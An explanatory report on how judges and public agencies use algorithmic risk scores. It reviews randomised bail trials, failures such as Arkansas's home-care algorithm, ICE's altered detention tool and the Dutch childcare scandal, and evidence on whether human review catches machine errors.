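In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It recommends some of them for an alternative sentence, but the judge may refuse. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the recommendation and that the tool's influence shrank over time. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, also found that Virginia's judges varied greatly in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

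Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. The selective-labels problem affects this result, because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The true rise in reoffending may therefore be larger.

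Virginia's judges departed from the advice sometimes out of mercy and, it seems, sometimes out of bias. Departures towards leniency were associated with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, and some of these may have been sound. According to guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender can get a medium or high COMPAS score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence, and a judge may reasonably see youth as a reason for mercy instead. But black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the advice.

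### The randomised trials

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes the trial as the first real-world experiment of its kind with algorithmic risk scores. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide on bail there saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for the other half but withheld it from the court, so they could measure how often commissioners reached the recommended outcome without seeing it.

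Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a similar trial with 9,855 cases in the four Utah counties where judges decide on paper. Adding up the cases in which the court's decision matched the recommendation gives these rates:

| | Matched without seeing it | Matched after seeing it | Difference |
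|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah counties | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 points |

The middle column shows that bail decisions agreed with the tool in three-quarters of cases in Dane County and half in Utah, but most of those decisions would have been the same without it. In both places, the score changed the overall rate of agreement by about six percentage points. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the same officials handled the cases with and without scores and may have learned what sort of record earns a high score.

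The same risk score can push a court towards jail or away from it, depending on what its judges were doing before. In most disagreements in Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner preferred release on a signature. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA. They released about 20% of the people for whom the PSA recommended release without bail when they didn't have the score, and about 28% when they did.

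Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results for Dane County in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score influenced decisions about some people more than others. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 58% were released on a signature when the commissioner had no score, compared with 45% when she had one. Most of this 13-point difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

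No other outcome changed significantly, including missed court dates, arrests for violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness. Police arrested 28% of people for a new offense when the court had the PSA and 27% when it did not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The second is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people, who would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay.

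The second explanation would matter even if the PSA were excellent. A risk score estimates what a person will do if the court does nothing, and courts usually treat a high score as a reason to act. Imai and colleagues point out that the score doesn't show whether acting would help. Cash bail might prevent one high-risk defendant from offending again, make no difference to another, and lead a third to offend when he otherwise wouldn't have, perhaps because he lost his job while in jail. All three could have the same score. A court that wants fewer missed hearings needs to know which defendants bail would make more likely to attend, and the PSA doesn't estimate that.

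Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores did not significantly change how often commissioners made two kinds of error: setting cash bail for people who would have behaved, and releasing people who would not have. They also compared the PSA's recommendations with the commissioner working alone, giving the two errors different weights. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. Below that ratio, the data did not clearly favour either option. The best policy they found, showing the score only when several risk factors coincided, would have avoided about one error per hundred cases.

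### When judges overrule the score

Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for. Commissioners in Dane County departed from a risk tool's recommendation more often, in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and judges in Utah did so in about half.

A high override rate could mean that judges have useful information that the tool lacks, or that they are adding mistakes of their own. The study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found evidence of both. Some judges beat the algorithm by making better use of aggravating circumstances that the score left out. Others did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was also outside the score but does little to predict whether someone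 will misbehave before trial.

The usual defence of overrides, that a judge sees the whole person, therefore holds for only some judges. A court can find out which judges by recording every override with its reason and checking the outcomes for the people released.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why advice may have so little influence on judges. The study covered 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of decisions. That level of accuracy was easier to reach because the magistrates refused release without money in 82.5% of all cases, and the researchers had first set aside the decisions that no good formula could predict. The comparison between magistrates is more informative: each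 ruled the same way on similar cases about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

If judges already follow private formulas, a risk score is one more formula, competing with a habit they have never been told is wrong. That would fit what happened in Kentucky, though nobody has tested this explanation there. The Harris County decisions that no formula could predict also deserve some respect. When the researchers checked a sample against the hearing records, every decision in it was explained by a clerical error, a charge in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

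### Modest effects, and tools that stay in use

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole literature that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. One pooled analysis of 22 studies was more favourable, finding that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% where courts used risk tools. If 50 in every 100 people would otherwise be jailed, that would reduce the number to about 39. But more than half of those studies had serious design weaknesses, and the trial in Dane County found no change in days spent in jail.

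Judges often overrule the score, and in Kentucky and Virginia its influence declined over time. These results count against the fear that judges will simply follow the score, but the fear is still reasonable for close cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The prosecutor wanted $300 bail and the defence wanted release on a signature. "I think it's a close call," the commissioner said, and followed the PSA. He used the score properly, as one factor among several, and it probably decided the case. The studies also concern simple points systems that produce a number. Judges might find it harder to ignore a system that writes a persuasive opinion for them to sign.

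Risk scores have not improved justice as hoped. Simulations with New York data suggested that better forecasts could let courts jail fewer people without more crime. But the tools used in practice were cruder than the model in those simulations, judges followed them selectively, and bail may change too few people's behaviour for better predictions to matter much. A better tool might still work, but a court can't infer a benefit from a tool's accuracy and has to measure what happens to defendants after judges start using it.

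Most courts haven't waited for such measurements. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, Ohio and Pennsylvania had passed laws providing for their own tools, and states such as Idaho and Indiana allowed or encouraged them. In 2026, Imai and colleagues counted dozens of American jurisdictions that give judges the PSA. Dane County was among those that went ahead early. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would supply the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit and no harm, came out four years later.

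## What happened when public agencies used scores and automated assessments?

An advisory tool is more likely to decide cases in practice in a public agency than in a courtroom. A judge can reject a risk score without anyone's permission, but agency officials answer to supervisors who may want a particular result.

Results varied widely across five systems used in home care in Arkansas, immigration detention in the United States, child protection in Pennsylvania, domestic violence cases in Spain and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. Most became well known because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often such systems fail. Langford warns against cherry-picking automation's failures and asks critics to count human officials' errors too.

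### Arkansas took the decision away from its nurses

Arkansas pays for carers who help severely disabled people to eat, wash and take medicine at home, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person with a long questionnaire and used their own judgment to set the weekly hours, up to a maximum of 56. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm called RUGs (Resource Utilization Groups), which used each person's diagnosis and answers to place them in one of 23 categories, each with a fixed number of hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, most people were eligible for fewer than 40 hours a week.

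The state agency kept formal authority, but nobody who had met the disabled person could change the result. RUGs therefore had final authority over the hours unless the person appealed.

Officials argued that the old system had allowed favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract from a 2018 report by The Verge. The worry is reasonable, since two nurses may give people with the same needs different hours of care. But recipients said the state had shown no evidence of such bias.

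The seven people who sued in state court had lost 43% of their hours on average. Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, told Calo and Citron that the change had harmed about 47% of recipients. But officials said that a substantial share had gained hours. The harms the plaintiffs described included going without food, lying in soiled clothes and falling more often, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service.

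Some of the cuts were mistakes even by the algorithm's own rules. During a federal trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had designed RUGs, to work through one plaintiff's case by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake. The Markup (2020) reported that the company that installed the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this error reduced the hours of hundreds of people. A nurse who suspected a mistake could no longer change the hours. Fries had advised the state to give people some room to adjust the results, and said that officials ignored him.

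The federal judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, stopped the use of RUGs because the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it.

Going back to the nurses then proved difficult. A federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban replied that federal rules required no algorithm and that the official had probably not seen all the facts. Meanwhile, Arkansas had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for their annual assessment. When a court stops the software, an agency that has dismantled its human process may have no other process to use. In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court accepted an emergency rule that had brought RUGs back.

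The state later replaced RUGs with another tool, ARIA, and new disputes followed. Medicaid rules require an agency to keep providing care while a timely appeal is pending. Three recipients said Arkansas had cut off or reduced their care anyway. The agency restored their care after lawyers intervened, and conceded that it had made mistakes. According to Midpage (2022), a federal appeals court let their claims proceed in December 2022 and held that recipients have a clearly established right to specific notice of a reduction. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports a $460,000 due process settlement that also required changes to the programme.

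Arkansas therefore had the safeguard of continued benefits on paper, but by these accounts some people needed a lawyer to get it.

### US immigration officers followed the tool after its advice changed

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the US government wants to deport. The law has allowed many of them to be released while their cases continue, and ICE has had to decide whether each person is dangerous or likely to flee. In 2013 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, which combined database records with interview answers. It could recommend release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer then agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

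Two people checked each recommendation, but ICE controlled which recommendations the tool could make. In February 2015, under President Obama, it removed the option of recommending bond. In June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the option of recommending release, even for people the tool rated as low risk for both danger and flight.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after the tool's recommendations changed suddenly in June 2017. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed that advice almost as often as they had when the tool gave it less frequently. If officers had been assessing each person independently, the change should have made little difference to their decisions. Supervisors also became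 more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Automation bias explains only part of this. Before the change, Hausman reports, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that officers may have lacked the independence to release someone the tool had recommended detaining.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, studied 33,413 cases from ICE's New York office. In February 2017, new instructions told officers to enforce the law against everyone, whatever their risk. Supervisors then overrode the risk assessment tool's recommendations more often for people rated a low danger to the public, with the rate rising from about 15% to almost 40% by May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release.

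ICE also used override rates to judge how well the tool worked, which gave the tool's designers a reason to keep adjusting it until it agreed with staff. The low override rate was partly a result of the agency rewriting the tool to match what staff already wanted, although a low rate is usually taken to mean that staff trust a tool or fail to check it. In New York, people rated a low danger to the public made up 14% of those detained without bond in 2016 and 29% in 2017.

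Changing the software had much the same effect as openly announcing and defending a policy to stop releasing low-risk people, but ICE faced far less scrutiny. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication to describe how the algorithm worked, about seven years after its national launch.

Lawyers challenged the practice in New York. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020, although ICE denied having a policy of refusing release (Counsel Stack, *Velesaca v. Wolf*). That December, the New York Civil Liberties Union told the court that ICE was still using the altered tool. NYCLU (2020) cites testimony from ICE's own witness. A 2022 settlement promised everyone a fair assessment. In March 2025 lawyers went back to court, alleging that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025.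 The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) puts the detention rate for that period at 99.8%.

ICE now also has a machine-learning tool called the Hurricane Score. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes it as a way to identify which people under supervision outside detention are most likely to abscond. The history of the earlier tool suggests that who can change the new tool's output, and whether they must tell anyone, matters at least as much as its accuracy.

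### Allegheny County's staff partly corrected wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline decide whether a call about possible neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses child welfare, benefits, criminal justice and other records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or become the subject of another call. Staff see a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", but staff can still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

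For some time the tool showed some wrong scores, because a fault in the database queries returned zeros where a family had a history and other details changed as cases developed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Most of the scores shown to staff were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The study is unusually valuable because no ethics board would have allowed researchers to create such errors on purpose.

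Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label only because of a wrong score. They were better at noticing danger that the tool had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were probably responding to real signs of danger, because social workers who visited the underestimated families opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other families in that range.

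Staff were less likely to correct for scores that were too high. They still investigated most of the people wrongly labelled mandatory, a higher rate than the 45% for calls in general. Some of those families may have had correct scores just below the threshold and other reasons for concern. But outside the highest range, there was no clear sign that staff corrected for inflated scores at all.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations for the staff's success. Staff could still open the county's records and see the history the tool had missed. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to do so without a score. The tool also didn't explain its score, which may have encouraged them to look for themselves. The study couldn't test these explanations separately, and people trained with the score from the start may do worse. Correcting individual cases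 also didn't reveal the underlying fault. Staff might have found it if the tool had displayed the facts it was using, though they might also have stopped checking the original records.

The county disclosed the fault and let researchers study it, which few agencies do. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Department of Justice was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

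### Spanish police can raise a rating but not lower it

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk of another attack. Until recently there were five levels, from "not appreciable" to "extreme". The level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional contact to constant police surveillance. Officers may raise the level if they think the software has missed something, but may not lower it.

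That restriction reflects how much worse it is to give a woman too little protection, which can lead to her death, than to waste police time by giving her too much. Even so, a 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. As with judges, agreement alone doesn't show that the software determined the outcome. The officer also influences the rating earlier, when interpreting the answers of a woman who may be frightened or inclined to play down what happened.

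In 2024 The New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. That doesn't prove the software ranks people badly. Suppose 85% of all women assessed receive those ratings. The other 15% would then account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in that smaller group would be about four and a half times as likely to be killed, even with the extra protection. A tool can rank people fairly well and still place most of the eventual victims in the low-risk group because that group is so large, so a low rating is a poor reason for an officer to stop looking for signs of danger.

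In 2020 Spain's National Court held the state liable for the death of a woman whose husband killed her after police using the VioGén risk assessment system had rated her risk as "not appreciable", the lowest category. VioGén 2, introduced in 2025, dropped that category.

### In the Netherlands, the harm began with a check

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Officials still made the formal decision about whether a parent had to repay. But Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials had to investigate applications the model had scored as high risk without receiving any explanation of the score.

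One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the agency €2.75 million the following year.

A check could ruin a family because of the repayment rule officials applied afterwards. A parent who had received €12,000 but could not document €400 of her own contribution might have to return the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Switching off the model would not have prevented the affair, because the model did not create that rule and many parents came under suspicion without the model's involvement. In 2014, for example, the authority stopped payments to families because of the childminding agency they used, and the National Ombudsman later criticised its treatment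 of 232 of them.

A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Choosing whom to investigate can be a harmful decision in itself. A family may lose its allowance while officials look for receipts from years ago, and fall behind on rent before anyone has decided whether it did something wrong. Yet people rarely receive reasons for being chosen or a chance to appeal, because the choice looks like preparation for a later decision.

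Choosing which applications to check also affects what the agency later believes about who makes errors. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain an error. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 20 and 5 errors respectively. Anyone who counts only the errors found would conclude that the first group makes four times as many mistakes. A model trained on those counts would select even more of that group's applications for checks.

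The same concern applies in Allegheny County, where 56% of investigated calls after the tool was introduced ended without the family being accepted for services or connected to an existing case. That was down from 63% before, so the tool may have spared some families a pointless visit. But the families in that 56% still had a government employee come to their door to ask whether the parents were harming their child. The tool also uses earlier contact with child welfare as an input, so a family's record may count against the family the next time somebody calls the hotline.

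### What allowed staff to correct the machine?

| System | Right at stake | Output | Who formally decided | How often staff departed from it | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Basic subsistence | Weekly hours of care | State agency | Nurses could not | Court orders in 2016 and 2018 |
| US immigration detention | Liberty | Recommendation to detain or release | ICE supervisor | Over half of release advice, almost no detention advice | Injunction in 2020, settlement in 2022 |
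| Allegheny child protection | Family life | Score from 1 to 20 | Hotline staff, with a supervisor for some calls | 34% of "mandatory" labels, 43% of wrong ones | County disclosed the fault |
| VioGén | Life and physical safety | Risk level | Police officer | About 5% of ratings | State held liable for a death in 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Basic subsistence and equal treatment | Selection for a check | Tax official | No comparable rate, as the model only chose whom to check | Fine in 2021, government resigned |

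The override rates are not strictly comparable, because an officer who raises a risk level is making a different kind of decision from a hotline worker who closes a call. The rates also don't measure the quality of the decisions. For example, ICE often overrode advice to release people, which kept more low-risk people in detention.

Access to other information helped in Allegheny County. Dutch officials had the applicant's file but not the reason for suspicion, which made it harder for them to see that the applicant might have done nothing wrong. But information isn't enough by itself. ICE officers had database records and interview answers for the people they detained, and still followed the tool when its advice changed.

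Allegheny County and ICE both required a supervisor to approve some departures from the tool, but the results differed. Allegheny's hotline staff still closed a third of the calls labelled mandatory, while ICE supervisors increasingly reversed their officers' decisions to release people. Requiring a supervisor's approval can provide a useful second check or strongly deter staff from disagreeing with the tool, depending on what the supervisor wants. An agency that tells staff they are free to disagree should be able to show that they sometimes do so in both directions without being overruled.

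The effect of workload is harder to separate from these other influences. Allegheny's overall investigation rate stayed at about 45% after the county introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many calls as it could. Hotline staff therefore had a practical reason to question a high score, since a needless visit took time from another child. In Spain, workload gives police a reason to leave the score unchanged, because raising a woman's risk level commits them to more work.

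### Could the affected person be heard?

The person affected by an error often knows about it first, but reporting it helps only if the listener can act on it. In Arkansas, a hearing officer overturned the cut to one man's care, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Appeals were much less useful in Idaho, which had a similar system for setting disabled people's care budgets. The state called its formula a trade secret, and a lawyer for the recipients said that the people handling appeals did not understand it either. He described their attitude as "It's beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result."

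A federal court found that Idaho's tool violated due process. More than 18% of the records the state used to build it were incomplete or unbelievable, and the state had known that up to 15% of recipients would not receive enough money. An appeal that doesn't let anyone question the formula can correct a wrong entry on a form but not errors like these.

People in immigration detention waited weeks for a full hearing. Abraham Uzategui, one of the plaintiffs in New York, was in detention from 18 February 2020 and first saw an immigration judge on 3 March. He then had until 9 April to consult a lawyer and prepare a request for bond. The plaintiffs alleged that judges granted bond to about 40% of those who reached a full hearing. If that is right, many people spent weeks in jail because assessments by the tool and two ICE employees had not led to the release that a judge later granted.

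In 2025 the government went further, taking the position that people who had entered the country illegally could not have a bond hearing, even if they had lived there for years. Under that position, no tool, officer or judge assesses the risk an individual poses, except in rare releases on humanitarian or public-interest grounds. Nine federal appeals courts have rejected the policy and two have accepted it, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who authorities say entered illegally two decades ago. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026) reports that, according to his lawyers, nobody has ever charged him with a crime.

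## Does a human with the final word catch the machine's errors?

Field records show how often officials overrule a machine, but seldom how often they were right to. Experiments can measure this because researchers can pick cases whose outcomes they already know. Much of the case for the advisory rule depends on whether humans catch the machine's errors, since a human with the final word makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she adds.

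Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. For a yes-or-no decision such as jail or release:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the judge misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. Suppose the bail software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the judge corrects 30% of its errors but overrides 4% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors. The judge corrects 15 and misses 35, but she also overrides 38 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 73 wrong decisions. Her review raises the error rate from 5% to 7.3%.

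Review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more cases than she spoils:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At a 5% error rate, she must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, which means more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, 15 of her 53 overrides are right.

| Machine's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to override a wrong output | Correct outputs she can afford to override, if she corrects 30% of errors |
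|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |

The better the machine, the more careful the reviewer has to be just to avoid doing harm. (The invented housing appeals discussed earlier sit exactly at the break-even point.)

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often wrong where rights are at stake. Suppose the judge may overturn only detention orders. Her 15 corrections then free people who would come to court, and her 38 mistakes release people who won't. Anyone who thinks wrongly jailing a person is more than about two and a half times as bad as wrongly releasing one should want her review, despite the higher error rate.

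The same judge may also be useful as a safeguard against a sudden fault, like the database error in Allegheny County. If the software's error rate jumped to 30%, she would cut it to about 24%. But she adds 2.3 percentage points of error in normal times and removes 6.2 during the fault, so the software would have to be faulty more than a quarter of the time before she reduced errors overall.

### Laypeople with a risk score in front of them

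In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured how well people use a bail score. They recruited 554 Americans online and showed each one short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw predictions from a model about as accurate as the PSA and COMPAS.

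Participants working alone had a false positive rate of 17.7%, compared with 14.8% for those who saw the model's prediction and 10.1% for the model by itself. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the predictions did better than the model over their 25 cases. Participants who felt more confident did worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. The formula requires a reviewer to tell good predictions from bad ones, and these participants had no reliable way to do so.

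When the model predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, participants moved about 68% of the way towards its prediction for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it predicted a lower risk, they moved about equally far for both.

Participants in the experiment saw only the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they knew almost nothing that could justify an override. A bail judge may know more, such as that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. The result shows that people struggle to improve on a model when both have the same information. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who have more information, such as Allegheny's hotline staff.

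A later experiment found that risk scores can change how much risk people accept, as well as how accurately they estimate it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports simulated bail and government loan decisions by 2,140 laypeople. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they responded to risk, whereas officials usually defend scores on the ground that they improve only the predictions. In the bail cases, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk, and government aid fell by 8.3%.

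These effects are modest, and judges may not react as laypeople do. But the error formula would not capture them, because there is no correct answer to how much risk a court should accept. If scores do affect judges in the same way, introducing scores changes bail policy without a vote or an announcement, even if judges keep the final word in every case.

### Do officials defer to the machine?

The usual worry about officials is automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it and for what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants.

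Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the experiments. They tested for it by comparing advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert, which would not detect people trusting both too much. In the second experiment, they did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade.

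Other work finds that people, including experts, often defer to machines. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

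Reviewers also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often erred by rejecting correct advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to help with that. Public debate about rubber-stamping concerns a low *d* in the formula. A high *f* gets little attention, though it can do more damage when the machine is usually right.

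Reviewers may also have the wrong aims. The EDPS reports on a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Such a reviewer may leave a discriminatory output in place even with the information, time and power to correct it.

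### Are people and machines better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most legal decisions do, the second figure was −0.27. A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the pooled result is close to a test of the advisory rule, although few of the tasks were legal.

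When people outperformed the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people did two tasks using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at each. They classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird images, and replaced at least 5% of its correct answers on the reviews with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

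That fits the table above, and it raises a difficulty for the advisory rule. Agencies usually buy software because they think it will do better than their staff, and staff are least likely to improve on software that does better than they do.

Most of those experiments predate widespread use of large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

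Both comparisons matter to a court. Where the law forbids a machine to decide alone, the practical choice is between a judge with the software and a judge without it, and on average the judge with the software does better. The comparison with the machine alone shows how much accuracy a court loses by keeping a human in charge. A country may accept that loss so that someone who can answer for the decision makes it, but it should know that it is probably giving up some accuracy.

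### Rules that reassure without protecting

Governments have mostly assumed that human review works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input, though none defines this precisely. Green found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them.

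Green argues that rules giving a human the final word can be worse than useless. If officials and the public believe that a human will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the tool is good enough to use. He finds the same problem in the *Loomis* ruling, which relied on the claim that the score had not changed the sentence. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and it then has to be accurate enough to justify those changes.

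Green also draws on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. People can find it harder to judge a prediction than to make one.

His conclusion that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms is well supported for laypeople and for many judges. There is less evidence for it among trained staff with their own sources of information, and he acknowledges Allegheny County as a contrary case. But part of his argument would still hold even if reviewers were excellent. A human check on each output can make a tool look acceptable when the real objection is to using it at all, as critics say of police facial recognition.

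Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" for similar reasons. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a person's action feeds back into the machine. Most decision systems have no such feedback. When a judge overrules a risk score, the tool usually isn't updated and gives the next similar defendant the same score. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for that effect.

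### Who takes the blame?

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can get the blame even though she had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Blaming the human protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

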